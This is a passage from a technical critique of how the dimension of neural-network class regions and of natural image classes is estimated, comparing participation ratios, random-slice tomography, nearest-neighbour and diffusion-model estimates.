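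The CLIP rows give a PR above 135,000. Noise spreads its variance perfectly evenly, so no other source of a million independent images should give a higher PR than noise does. A value above 135,000 would take at least 1.31 million images, but the paper's convergence plots for CLIP stop at a million. The figure must therefore come from a larger sample, an adjustment or a mistake. In the experiment with small images, the PR of 2,650 doesn't establish that the search affected the samples, because Salvatore and colleagues give no sample size. The PR is clearly below the noise value for a million images, but about 19,000 images of pure noise would also have a PR of 2,650.

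The sample-size effect lowers the estimate of the networks' dimension. Correcting for it raises the ImageNet value from 130,000 to about 149,400, even closer to the full 150,528. However, this corrected value is for a set of altered noise images, and a set of unaltered ones would have nearly the same dimension.

### Starting from something other than noise

If the samples keep most of their starting image, starting from a different kind of image should give a different dimension. In an unreviewed post, a blogger started from uniformly coloured images and obtained a PR of about 3 and a 2NN estimate of about 13. The post describes little of the set-up, so these numbers are weak evidence on their own.

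The PR was about 3,060 when the search started from images with 3,072 dimensions, and about 3 when it started from images of uniform colour, which have three. These results are close to what one would predict. Three numbers, for red, green and blue, fix the colour of a uniform image, so a random collection of such images has a PR of 3, and the PR will stay close to 3 if the search makes only small changes. The 2NN estimate can rise more because it depends on small differences between close neighbours.

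Salvatore and colleagues also ran the search from photographs of other classes, with "truck" as the target, and found that it had to move them slightly less far than it moved noise. They report only these distances, not the dimension of the resulting images. An ordinary network misclassifies photographs after tiny changes, so the resulting images would still look like photographs, and their PR would probably be close to the photographs' own value of about 10. It would be strange to conclude that the "truck" set has ten dimensions, but nothing in the procedure makes 3,060 a better estimate.

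A PR describes a collection of points, and a set can supply many different collections, so the PR of the set itself depends on how much weight each part gets. The natural choice is to give equal volumes equal weight, but the search does not sample this way. The PR of the points it finds might still be close to that of uniform draws. Practically all of the cube consists of noise images, so if a class fills more than a vanishing share of the cube, most of its members will be noise too, and uniform draws from it would also have a PR near 3,072. The search alone does not show whether a class fills that much, because it does not measure volume. A set made of thin threads or sheets could pass close to every noise image and still fill almost none of the cube.

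### What the noise samples can establish

If the "cat" set were a flat, twenty-dimensional disc, every search would end on the disc, wherever it started, and the PR of the samples could not exceed 20. But the samples from an ordinary network spread out in nearly every direction in the cube, and they do belong to its set, because the network labels them with at least 90% confidence. So the set cannot lie in or close to any flat space of a few dozen dimensions.

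The small size of the change that the search makes to the noise is also a finding about the network. An ordinary classifier has confident "cat", "truck" and "ship" regions within a short step of almost any patch of static, and high-dimensional space does not make this inevitable. The search starts from the same kind of noise for every network, but it has to move the images much further for the most robust ones, and the PR of their samples falls to about 250. Apart from whatever the added noise and momentum contribute, this difference comes from the networks, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than any single value.

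Even so, a lower PR doesn't necessarily mean a thinner set, because stretching a set in one direction also lowers its PR, as with the disc earlier. The drop can be large in high dimensions. For example, moving every CIFAR-size noise image five units along one shared direction, half forwards and half backwards, cuts the PR from 3,072 to about 120. Salvatore and colleagues interpret the lower values in robust networks as the set becoming compressed. The eigenvalues they plot spread out as robustness increases, which fits that interpretation, but some of the drop could come from a few directions becoming longer.

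A fairer sample would need a search that continues after it enters the set, making random moves that stay above the threshold until the image no longer depends on its starting point. With 3,072 or more dimensions, this could take very long, and the search might never cross between separate pieces of the set. Repeating the estimates from photographs and reporting the pure-noise values beside them would take much less computation. In 2022, Fort and colleagues instead estimated dimension from how many dimensions a random flat slice of input space needs before it meets the set, which does not require a representative sample of the set.

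## Estimating dimension with random slices of input space

Two random lines on an endless sheet of paper almost always cross. In three-dimensional space two random lines almost always miss each other, but a random line and a random plane meet at a point, and two random planes meet along a line. In general, if we call points, lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents "flats", a random flat of dimension d and another of dimension n in a D-dimensional space will meet if

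d + n ≥ D

and miss if the sum is smaller.

This rule lets us find a flat's dimension without sampling its points, as long as we can test whether a random slice of the space hits it. We start with one-dimensional slices and add dimensions until the slices begin to hit. If that happens at 50 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space, the flat has 3,022 dimensions. Below that point, the slices miss by a distance proportional to √((D − n − d)/D), which shrinks as the slice dimension d grows. Fort and colleagues derived this relationship and confirmed it in simulations.

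In 2022, Fort and colleagues used random slices of input space to estimate the dimension of the regions that a network assigns to a class. They call this method subspace tomography.

### The procedure

To measure a network's "cat" region, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a training photograph of some other class, such as a truck, as the base point X0.
2. Draw d random directions v1 to vd in input space, all at right angles to one another. The slice consists of every image of the form X0 + θ1·v1 + … + θd·vd.
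3. Start at the photograph, where every θ is zero, and let the Adam optimiser adjust the d values of θ to raise the probability of "cat".
4. Record the cat probability at the end of the search.
5. Do this ten times for each value of d, with a new photograph and new directions each time.
6. Fit a smooth curve to the recorded probabilities, and find the slice dimension d* at which it crosses 50%. The estimate for the region is D − d*.

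The curve has the form

p(d) = A + B / (1 + (C/d)^(1/s))

where A, B, C and s are constants that the fit chooses. It rises from A for very small slices towards A + B for very large ones. The fit needs this freedom because some networks never reach 100% for a class, while in other cases a search along a single line already exceeds 10%.

A threshold of 50% guarantees that "cat" is the network's top class, but it is much less strict than the 90% Salvatore and colleagues use. The search may also miss a cat region that the slice contains, which makes d* too high and the reported dimension too low.

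Most of the information is in d*, although large relative changes in d* tend to look small in the reported dimension. If d* doubles from 30 to 60, the search needs twice as many directions to find a cat, but the estimated dimension falls only from 3,042 to 3,012.

Searching in random slices comes from research on training. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension* (2018) restricted training to random slices of a network's parameter space and gradually raised the slice's dimension. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (Larsen, Fort and colleagues, 2021) used high-dimensional geometry to explain why such training switches from failure to success at a certain slice dimension. The 2022 study applies the same geometry to images.

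### Gaussian width and Gordon's theorem

A flat has infinite length in n directions and no thickness in the others. A class region is less tidy, so the counting rule needs a substitute for n. Fort and colleagues base theirs on the Gaussian width of a set T:

w(T) = ½ E[ max g·(x − y) ], with the maximum over all points x and y in T

Here g is an arrow with D coordinates drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and E is the average over many such arrows. For each arrow, the formula uses the two points of T furthest apart along its direction. Since the arrow's length is close to √D, the Gaussian width is about √D times half of T's average extent over all directions. Larsen and colleagues note that a solid d-dimensional ball of radius r has a Gaussian width of about r√d, so the squared width of a ball of radius 1 is about d, its dimension.

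For other sets the squared width also depends on size, so the method first puts every set on a common scale. It projects each point of the class region along a line towards the base photograph, onto a sphere of radius 1 around that photograph. The result resembles the region's outline as seen from the photograph. The projection doesn't change which slices hit the region, because a slice that contains the photograph and one other point also contains the whole line through them.

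Gordon's escape theorem, from 1988, applies to sets on such a sphere. Let S be a closed set on the sphere, and let k = D − d be the number of dimensions that a random slice through the centre lacks. If w(S) is less than a_k, then

P(the slice misses S) ≥ 1 − 3.5 · exp( −(a_k − w(S))² / 18 )

where a_k is the average length of an arrow with k standard normal coordinates, very nearly √k. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the theorem with the same constants. When w(S)² is well below D − d, a miss is practically certain. The guarantee disappears when w(S)² reaches D − d, just as random flats stop missing each other when n reaches D − d. The squared width therefore takes the place of n, and Fort and colleagues define the effective dimension of a region T, seen from X0, as

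d_eff(T, X0) = w²(projection of T onto the unit sphere around X0)

For a flat of dimension n this gives n again.

The theorem only guarantees misses. In *Living on the edge* (2013), Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues proved the matching result for convex cones, that a random slice is likely to hit once the dimensions of the slice and the cone add up to clearly more than D. Larsen and colleagues point out that if a region is not convex as seen from the base point, such a slice is only sure to hit a version of the region with its gaps and dents filled in. A region of scattered fragments could therefore have a large width even though most slices miss it.

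That caveat does not apply to frequent hits, which are evidence of a large width whatever the region's shape. However, the constants in Gordon's theorem are loose. Suppose 30-dimensional slices of the 3,072-dimensional CIFAR-10 space hit a region half the time. The counting rule gives an effective dimension of 3,042, but the theorem's inequality guarantees only a width of at least about 49.2, and therefore an effective dimension of at least about 2,400, which is still very high. The exact values above 3,000 in the 2022 study therefore depend on a sharper switch from misses to hits than the theorem guarantees.

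Unlike the participation ratio, the squared width has the advantage that adding points to a set can never lower it if the base point is fixed. A stricter confidence threshold only removes points, so it cannot increase this effective dimension.

### Extent and nearness

A solid ball shows what the measure responds to. Let its radius be r and its centre a distance R from the base point. Seen from there, the ball fills a circular cone whose half-angle α satisfies sin α = r/R. Amelunxen and colleagues showed that a cone of this kind has a dimension of D sin²α, give or take about one, so the ball's effective dimension is approximately

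D (r/R)²

In the CIFAR-10 space, a ball has an effective dimension of about 31 when its centre is ten radii away, 768 at two radii, and about 2,540 at 1.1 radii. Its strict dimension is 3,072 at every distance, as is the participation ratio of points drawn evenly from it. Larsen and colleagues compare the effect of distance to looking for the moon in a random direction of the night sky, where the chance of seeing it increases as one gets closer.

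They also give a lower bound for an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions:

d_eff ≳ Σ r_i² / (R² + r_i²)

Each axis of the ellipsoid contributes a number between 0 and 1 to the bound. The contribution is almost 1 if the axis's radius r_i is much larger than R, the distance to the base point, and almost 0 if r_i is much smaller. For an ellipsoid with 100 axes of radius 100 and 2,972 axes of radius 1, the bound is about 128 at a distance of 10 units, and most of it comes from the long axes. At 2 units the bound rises to about 694 because the short axes contribute much more, and they now account for most of it.

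An estimated dimension of 3,000 for a class could come from an enormous region or from a modest one that almost touches the base photograph. A ball with a radius of 5 units would have to come within 0.06 units of the photograph to produce that estimate. Nearness plausibly explains part of the result for ordinary networks, since changes of less than 1.7 units are enough to make them misclassify practically any photograph.

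Fort and colleagues average over many base photographs and report, without giving numbers, that drawing the base points from other distributions made no difference. If this holds for base points at quite different distances from the class regions, it favours the explanation that the regions are very large, because the effective dimension of a small region would change with distance.

### Images outside the cube

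Fort and colleagues' definition of a class region includes points outside the cube, and they don't describe a way to keep the search inside it. Clipping the values after each step, as Salvatore and colleagues do, would not work here because it generally moves an image off the slice.

The lack of limits on pixel values can raise the estimate a great deal. For example, if a classifier has two classes with a flat border between them, a random line through any point will cross the border somewhere, so one dimension is enough and the method returns D − 1, whatever the classifier has learned. But the crossing may be far outside the cube. If the nearest point of the border is one unit away, a random line in the CIFAR-10 space typically crosses it after about 80 units, while the cube's longest diagonal is only 55. A 30-dimensional slice can reach the border in about 10 units, but moving that far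 still changes a typical pixel value by about 0.18, enough to push many dark and bright pixels out of range.

Some of the images the searches found must lie outside the cube. If a photograph has s values that are exactly 0 or 1, each can move in only one direction without leaving the range. The directions that respect all these limits form a cone, and results by Amelunxen and colleagues imply that its dimension is D − s/2. A random slice through the photograph therefore needs more than about s/2 dimensions to be likely to contain any other valid image. A patch of 48 pure white pixels, less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 photograph, has 144 such values, so a slice through a photograph with this patch would need about 72 dimensions. The main network in the 2022 study reached 50% with fewer than 72 dimensions in every class.

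The cube can therefore have a low effective dimension. Measured from the all-white image, where s is 3,072, its effective dimension is only 1,536, and no class region inside it can exceed that. Within the cube, the class regions would have lower values than those Fort and colleagues report, at least when measured from photographs with many pure black or white values. The size of the difference depends on the photographs and the network.

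### Results for trained networks

The main experiments used ResNet20, a common 20-layer image classifier, which reached over 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. All ten of its class regions had an effective dimension above 3,000 out of a possible 3,072, far above any of Fort and colleagues' estimates for the photographs. A second ResNet20, trained from a different random start, gave consistent results.

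The result does not seem to depend on the type of network. Dimension estimates were also close to the maximum for a simple four-layer network with 76% accuracy and a Vision Transformer, which has a very different design, with 97% accuracy. The same was true of a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

Fort and colleagues also found that slices needed somewhat more dimensions to reach a class when each direction changed a single pixel value than when each direction changed all the values. The difference was small compared with the 3,072 dimensions of the input space, and it disappeared when each direction changed even a few values.

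The target can also be a mixture of probabilities, such as 50% for each of two classes or 10% for each of the ten. Fort and colleagues used such targets to measure the regions between classes, where the network's probabilities are split, as well as the regions where it confidently predicts one class.

#### Labels and training data

Training does not always produce class regions of high effective dimension. Fort and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a ResNet20 until it had memorised them all, which taught it nothing that would help it classify new photographs. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its slices needed considerably more dimensions to reach 50% than those of a network trained on the correct labels, so its class regions had a lower effective dimension.

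Training on more images also clearly raised the effective dimension of every class. Fort and colleagues trained ResNets on 250, 500, 1,500, 5,000, 15,000 and 50,000 images, each until it classified all its training images correctly. The effective dimension was far below the maximum of 3,072 with the smallest sets and close to it with the full set. Adding altered copies of the images raised it further. They suggest that additional images connect previously separate parts of a class region, but they did not test this.

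These two experiments help interpret the rest. All of their networks fit their own training images perfectly, so the slices must be measuring differences in how the networks respond to images they have not seen.

#### Width and training time

Wider networks, which have more units per layer, had class regions of higher effective dimension. One sentence in the appendix states the opposite, but this is almost certainly an error, because it contradicts the paper's graphs, its main text and a later sentence in the same appendix.

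The dimension both rose and fell during training. In the first rounds it depended heavily on the random starting values. It was low at an intermediate stage, when even large slices rarely reached a confident region, and then rose until the end of training. Fort and colleagues do not determine the cause. Part of the late rise could come from larger scores, which enlarge the confident regions without changing any labels.

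#### Ensembles

Larger training sets, wider networks and longer training all improved accuracy and, at least late in training, raised the dimension. An ensemble averages the probabilities that several independently trained networks assign to the same image. This usually improves accuracy too, but in the 2022 study the effective dimension fell as the ensemble grew.

Fort and colleagues explain this with the counting rule. If every network in the ensemble has to classify an image as "cat", the image must lie where all their "cat" regions overlap. The overlap of random flats lacks as many dimensions as the flats lack in total, so if a single network needs slices of 30 dimensions, three networks should need about 90. The measurements fit this pattern well for small ensembles.

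The explanation is only approximate, because two networks can average 50% without an overlap if one assigns "cat" a probability of 100% and the other assigns it 0%. The experiment still shows that accuracy and effective dimension do not always rise together.

### Noise and other corruptions

Fort and colleagues also compared effective dimension with robustness to ordinary image damage. They trained wide residual networks of 11 widths, each from 15 random starts. In one test, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel value and measured how much accuracy the networks lost. In another, they used CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 types of corruption. On both tests, networks whose class regions had a higher effective dimension were more robust. Salvatore and colleagues later found the reverse for adversarial attacks.

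Noise of this strength moves a CIFAR-10 image about 2.8 units, further than the 1.7 units that an 8/255 attack allows. But the direction is random, whereas an attacker picks the most damaging one. Fort and colleagues did not measure accuracy under attack.

The correlation is also weaker evidence than the number of networks suggests. The effective dimension was computed for only two of the ten classes because of the computation required. The networks also differed in width, and wider ones had class regions of higher dimension. If wider networks are also more robust to noise for some other reason, the same correlation would appear even if dimension had no direct link to robustness.

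### A second estimate, without noise images

The 2022 study avoids the main weakness of the 2026 sampling, which starts from noise. Fort and colleagues start from photographs, and they estimate dimension from the number of random directions the search needs, not from how varied the resulting images are. If the region were thin and close to a flat surface of a few dozen dimensions, the search would need slices of around 3,000 dimensions, but for the main network, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough.

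The two estimates are similar, at about 3,060 for the participation ratio and above 3,000 for the slices, but the methods differ too much for this to be a close numerical confirmation. The slice method uses a lower confidence threshold and allows impossible pixel values. It also gives a higher estimate when the class manifold is closer to the base photograph, which the participation ratio does not. Salvatore and colleagues do not cite the earlier study or compare their values with it. Fort and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks, so their results cannot be used to check the much lower participation ratio of about 250 that the 2026 study found for the most robust ones.

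## The dimension of natural classes and of human concepts

Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of human concepts by applying the same two estimators to a dataset's photographs of each class. For single CIFAR-10 classes, the participation ratio (PR) was about 10 and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate (2NN) was 20 to 24. The PR was about 20 for the nine ImageNet classes they examined. For LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, the PR was about 20 and the 2NN estimate was about 45.

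Concluding from these numbers that the human concept of a cat has about twenty dimensions requires two doubtful assumptions: that the estimators measure the dimension of the photographs correctly, and that the photographs represent everything people would recognise as a cat.

### How a full-dimensional set can have a low PR

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs differ much more in their large light and dark areas than in fine detail. When natural images are written as sums of waves, the average power of a wave falls roughly as 1/k², where k is the number of cycles that fit across the picture. Salvatore and colleagues use this regularity to judge how natural their networks' samples look.

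Now imagine a program that makes grey images by drawing the strength of every wave independently from a bell curve, with a variance of 1/k². Its images look like clouds or smudges and never like cats. Every wave can vary freely, so 32 by 32 images have 1,023 independent directions, plus one for overall brightness. Their PR, leaving out brightness, is

PR = (Σ 1/k²)² / Σ 1/k⁴

where the sums run over all the waves. This comes to about 71. For 224 by 224 images, which have 50,175 such directions, it is about 180.

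Differences in overall brightness lower the PR much further. If brightness accounts for 30% of the total variance, the PR of the small smudges drops from 71 to about 10, the value for CIFAR-10 classes. For the large smudges, a brightness share of just over a fifth lowers it to about 20, the value for ImageNet. When a single direction has 30% of the variance, the PR stays below 11.2 no matter how many directions share the rest.

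Smudges that vary in every possible direction can have the same PR as photographs. The low values show that a few coarse patterns account for most of the variance in photographs, but not that a few variables are enough to describe a cat picture.

### A PR of 10 and a PR of 260

In 2022, Fort and colleagues also measured single CIFAR-10 classes and obtained a PR of 260 ± 30, about 25 times the 2026 value for the same kind of photographs.

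Another of the 2022 results suggests that the higher figure, 260, is not a PR in the usual sense. Fort and colleagues found that 98 ± 20 principal directions account for 90% of the variance in a class. The PR is highest when those directions share the 90% equally, which limits it to 98/0.9², or about 121, for 98 directions and about 146 for 118, the top of the range. A PR of 260 is therefore impossible unless they used a different formula or prepared the images differently for the two calculations. A PR of 10 is compatible with the 98 directions, because the PR can be low when one or two directions account for a large share of the variance.

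Fort and colleagues do not print their formula, so we can only guess at the cause. They may have used standard deviations instead of variances. Taking square roots makes the directions look much more equal, and for the small smudges with 30% of their variance in brightness, it would raise the result from 10 to about 420. CIFAR-10 photographs should give a lower number, since 90% of their variance lies in only 98 directions, compared with about 390 for the smudges. A value of 260 would be plausible. Whatever the cause, the value of 10 fits the other evidence better.

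The third 2022 figure is an effective dimension of 4.5, which they describe as the measure they use indirectly for networks. It is not directly comparable to the networks' 3,000 or more, because a finite collection of images cannot score high on this measure. The squared Gaussian width of N points on a unit sphere is at most 2 ln N. This limit is about 17 for the 5,000 training photographs of a CIFAR-10 class, and it would be the same for 5,000 images of random noise. The slice experiments on networks searched continuous regions, where this limit does not apply.

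### Counting dimensions from neighbours

Smudges and photographs can have the same PR but different 2NN estimates. A rough calculation like the earlier one for pure noise suggests that 5,000 of the small smudges should have a 2NN estimate of around 60, well above the 20 to 24 for photographs. This is some evidence that photographs are more tightly constrained than smooth random images, although it does not determine how many dimensions photographs have.

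The best-known measurements of this kind are by Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They used a maximum-likelihood method, which resembles 2NN but uses more neighbours. If T_j is the distance from an image x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at x is

m_k(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(T_k / T_j) ]^(−1), summing over j from 1 to k − 1

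Suppose the three nearest neighbours are 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 units away. The logarithms of 1.10/1.00 and 1.10/1.05 are 0.095 and 0.047. Their average is 0.071, and the estimate is the inverse of that, about 14. Neighbours at more similar distances would give a higher estimate, for the same reason as in 2NN. To get one figure for a dataset, Pope and colleagues average the inverses of these estimates over many images and invert the result.

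Nobody knows the true dimension of a set of photographs, so one test of the estimation method used artificial pictures. They came from BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet that turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture. BigGAN generated pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, with all but ten of the 128 numbers held at zero. Only ten numbers varied, so the set of pictures could have at most ten dimensions. The estimates settled around ten as the number of pictures grew.

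For real photographs, raising the number of neighbours, k, from 3 to 20 raised the estimated dimension from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet. These estimates are for whole datasets, but the method uses only each image's nearest neighbours, so they should be roughly comparable with estimates for single classes. The values from Salvatore and colleagues are in the same range.

Resolution may also affect the dimension. Pope and colleagues estimated a dimension of only about 15 to 22 for pairs of ImageNet classes after shrinking the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. Shrinking removes fine detail, which could lower the dimension. But a pair of classes also contains far fewer pictures than the full dataset, and that alone could lower the estimate.

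The agreement between the two teams gives their estimates only limited support, because both methods rely on near neighbours and may fail in the same way. If images vary along twenty independent variables, 5,000 photographs are enough to cover every combination of only about 1.5 settings per variable. The BigGAN check shows that the method can detect ten dimensions, but not whether it would detect two hundred. In preliminary experiments by Pope and colleagues, 2NN did not give reasonable estimates for some of their natural and synthetic images. Salvatore and colleagues, by contrast, consider their photograph samples large enough for 2NN to be reliable.

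Dimension estimates from neighbours can be badly wrong. In *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Osada (2026) created artificial data with 900 dimensions inside a 3,072-dimensional space, the size of the CIFAR-10 cube. Two methods that use each point's 200 nearest neighbours were off by 825 and 891 on average, so they apparently returned about 75 and 9. Osada did not include 2NN or the maximum-likelihood method in this test, but they have the same difficulty with distant neighbours. An estimate of 20 or 40 from such methods is therefore weak evidence against a true dimension in the hundreds.

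### Higher estimates from diffusion models

Image generators can be used to estimate dimension without comparing neighbours. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. For any noisy image, it estimates the score, the direction of change that increases the image's probability fastest.

*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) shows how to estimate a dimension from the scores. If photographs lie on a thin surface and a little noise pushes one of them off it, the shortest way back is at right angles to the surface, and the score points that way. The method makes four slightly noisy copies of one image for every axis of the input space and counts the independent directions their scores span. These directions are at right angles to the surface, so the remaining ones run along it, and their number is the surface's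 dimension.

In a 100-dimensional space, the method gave 11 and 51 for spheres of dimension 10 and 50. For a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, it gave the correct dimension, 1, while a standard method that fits a flat subspace gave 98.

*A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) presents a faster method, which uses the model to find how quickly the density of images falls as noise increases. Noise of strength σ spreads a d-dimensional surface out in the D − d directions at right angles to it, so near the surface

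ln(density) ≈ constant − (D − d) ln σ

For a line in three-dimensional space, the density falls as 1/σ², so the slope is −2 and the dimension is 3 − 2 = 1.

On simple images, both approaches give much higher values than nearest-neighbour methods do. MNIST is a collection of 784-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Pope and colleagues estimated its dimension at 7 to 13. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* gives an average of about 130 for MNIST and about 170 for a similar collection of clothing pictures. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites score-based results of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and says that the maximum-likelihood method severely underestimates the dimension of images.

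Part of the disagreement may be about scale, since a digit could have ten dimensions at one scale and a hundred at another. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* tested its method on a thin doughnut-shaped surface. The estimated dimension was 2 with little noise and fell to 1 with more, because from far away the doughnut looks like a ring. Small amounts of noise reveal fine variation, such as the exact edge of a pen stroke. Even neighbouring photographs in a dataset are usually far apart, so estimates based on them mostly reflect coarser differences.

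Diffusion estimates are also unreliable for larger images. When *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* applied them to CIFAR-10 with a different type of network, its automatic method for choosing the noise level stopped giving sensible results. The estimates could still rank pictures from simple to complex, and the ranking correlated strongly (0.82) with the pictures' compressed file sizes.

In Osada's 3,072-dimensional tests, that paper's method was off by about 8 dimensions for a flat 900-dimensional set and by about 780 for a curved one. For a curved mixture of sets with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions, its average error was 1,241. The method from Stanczuk and colleagues was off by 2,171 for the 900-dimensional sets, which suggests that it returned 3,071, nearly the whole space. Osada's own method counts only the directions in which probability barely changes. Its average error was 6.6 over nine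 tests, but Osada cautions that nobody knows whether a diffusion model's scores are accurate enough for this on complex real data.

| Images | Method | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | PR | about 10 | Salvatore and colleagues |
| One CIFAR-10 class | PR, formula not given | 260 | Fort and colleagues |
| One CIFAR-10 class | Directions with 90% of the variance | 98 | Fort and colleagues |
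| One CIFAR-10 class | 2NN | 20 to 24 | Salvatore and colleagues |
| All of CIFAR-10 | Maximum likelihood | 13 to 26 | Pope and colleagues |
| One ImageNet class | PR | about 20 | Salvatore and colleagues |
| All of ImageNet | Maximum likelihood | 26 to 43 | Pope and colleagues |
| One LSUN category | 2NN | about 45 | Salvatore and colleagues |
| All of MNIST | Maximum likelihood | 7 to 13 | Pope and colleagues |
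| All of MNIST | Diffusion model | about 130 | *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* |

PR and neighbour methods generally give a dimension of about twenty for photographs of a class. If the MNIST results are a guide, a cat photograph could well vary in hundreds of ways when fine detail is included, which is still far below 3,072.

### From photographs to what people recognise

The human counterpart of a network's perceptual manifold for the class "cat" should include every image that people would confidently call a cat, such as drawings, photographs with odd colours and pictures with specks of dust. The photographs in a dataset are a small part of this set.

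People still see a cat when faint noise changes every pixel value independently, so the set of images people see as cats, like the network's set, has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. Pope and colleagues used such noise to raise the dimension of real datasets. They added random noise with a chosen number of dimensions to each picture, which guarantees that the new dataset has at least that many dimensions.

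Faint noise barely affects the PR. If each pixel value in a class of photographs has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the class has a PR of 10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 raises the PR only to about 10.8. Surrounding the photographs with static raises it much more. Shrinking each photograph to 16 by 16 pixels and filling the rest of the 32 by 32 image with random values raises the PR to about 230. Placing an unshrunk 32 by 32 photograph in the middle of a 224 by 224 field of static raises it to about 33,000, though most people would presumably still recognize a cat in the photograph.

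The blogger who started the network search from uniformly coloured images tried something similar with noisy pictures, and reported a dimension of about 250 by both PR and 2NN. The blogger seems to have been the only judge of whether the cats were recognisable. The PR estimate is still easy to believe, because it is close to the calculated 230.

None of these numbers is the dimension of the human concept, because the PR depends on which members of the set we collect, as it does for networks. If we weighted the set by volume, clean photographs would hardly count, because each has a vast number of noisy versions. To measure the human set properly, we would have to change images step by step and ask people at each step whether they still see a cat.

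Psychologists have estimated how many dimensions underlie people's judgements of how similar objects are. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) showed people three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. From about 1.5 million answers on 1,854 objects, they built a model that predicts the choices using 49 dimensions, such as whether something is an animal or made of metal. A later version with more answers has 66. These dimensions describe how objects differ from one another in people's minds. They do not measure how many ways the pixels of a cat picture can change while people still see a cat, so neither 49 nor 66 can replace the twenty in the comparison with networks.

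Salvatore and colleagues could reply that their main point does not depend on the exact dimension of human concepts. An ordinary network confidently labels some images that look like pure static as cats, and people do not. This difference remains whether the human set has an effective dimension of 20, 250 or 33,000.

The reply is good, and it is a reason to compare volumes instead of dimensions. Suppose, generously, that people still recognise a cat when every pixel value may change by up to 0.4 in either direction. One photograph and all its altered versions would then fill at most 0.8^3072 of the cube, or about one part in 10^297. Framed pictures fill more of the cube because the static can be anything. With the same tolerance, a 16 by 16 cat in its frame fills about one part in 10^74. To get the size of the human set, we would have to multiply by the number of distinct cat pictures, which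 nobody knows. But practically every image in the cube is static that people would not see as a cat, so the human set must be a tiny fraction of the cube. If the network's set fills a substantial share of the cube, it could be exponentially larger than the human set, even though both have all 3,072 dimensions.

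## The measured gap between networks and natural images

Salvatore and colleagues base their claim of an exponential mismatch on two ordinary classifiers and on CLIP. The classifiers are WideResNet-28-10, the undefended CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, and ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network that labels 76.52% of test images correctly. Both have a robust accuracy of 0%. The CLIP model is ViT-B/32, a standard version.

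| Network and target | Axes | Network PR | Network 2NN | Photograph PR | Photograph 2NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CLIP at 32 by 32 pixels, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
| CLIP at 32 by 32 pixels, "a photo of a truck" | 3,072 | 2,652 | at least 420 | 11 | 23 |
| ResNet-50, nine ImageNet classes | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not estimated | about 20 | not estimated |
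| CLIP ViT-B/32 at full size, LSUN scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |

The size of the gap depends on the estimator and the image resolution. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the network's PR is about 300 times that of the photographs, while its 2NN estimate is at least 25 times theirs. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture. With ImageNet, PR is about 42 times as high for the network but only twice as high for the photographs, so the ratio grows from about 300 to about 6,500, mostly because of the extra pixels.

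The values in the network columns are also close to those expected from pure noise. The photograph columns describe datasets, which contain only part of what people recognise.

### The gibberish control

To test whether the high dimension came from the meaning of the text, the team in the full-size experiment gave CLIP descriptions of scenes, such as "a photo of a bedroom", and one string of nonsense, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". It did not come from the meaning, since the estimates for the nonsense string were statistically indistinguishable from those for the real descriptions. The samples looked like static in every case.

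The figure of 135,000 therefore doesn't measure the content of CLIP's concept of a bedroom, and we have no reason to expect a higher figure for a richer concept. As noted earlier, the agreement may only reflect the noise from which the search starts. A more informative control would move the same noise images equally far in random directions and estimate their dimension again. If the result were still about 135,000, we could learn very little about CLIP from the figure.

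The experiment shows that a very high CLIP score requires neither a meaningful text nor a recognisable picture. The search reached a score of 0.6 with a meaningless text, whereas a photograph typically scores only about 0.3 with a vague description of itself.

### From dimension to "exponentially many" images

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks must accept exponentially many images that people would not, because the networks' sets have far more dimensions than the photographs and volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They write that a 3,060-dimensional set "fills up nearly all of image space" and make the same claim about CLIP.

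The argument is weak where it moves from dimension to volume. Sets of different dimension have no common unit of volume, just as the length of a wire can't be compared with the capacity of a bucket. An exactly twenty-dimensional set has zero volume in a 3,072-dimensional cube, however far it extends, so the ratio of the two volumes would be infinite.

Counting small cells gives a finite ratio, but the lengths of the sides then matter as much as the number of dimensions. A 20-dimensional cube whose sides are ten cells long contains 10^20 cells. A 3,060-dimensional cube whose sides are only 1% longer than a cell has a smaller volume, about 10^13 cells.

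Neither estimator measures these lengths, because PR compares the variances in different directions and 2NN uses the ratio of two distances. Shrinking a network's whole collection of samples to a thousandth of its width would leave both estimates unchanged but reduce the volume the samples span by a factor of 10^9216. Even much milder shrinking removes almost all the volume, as in the earlier example of a cube with sides of 0.9.

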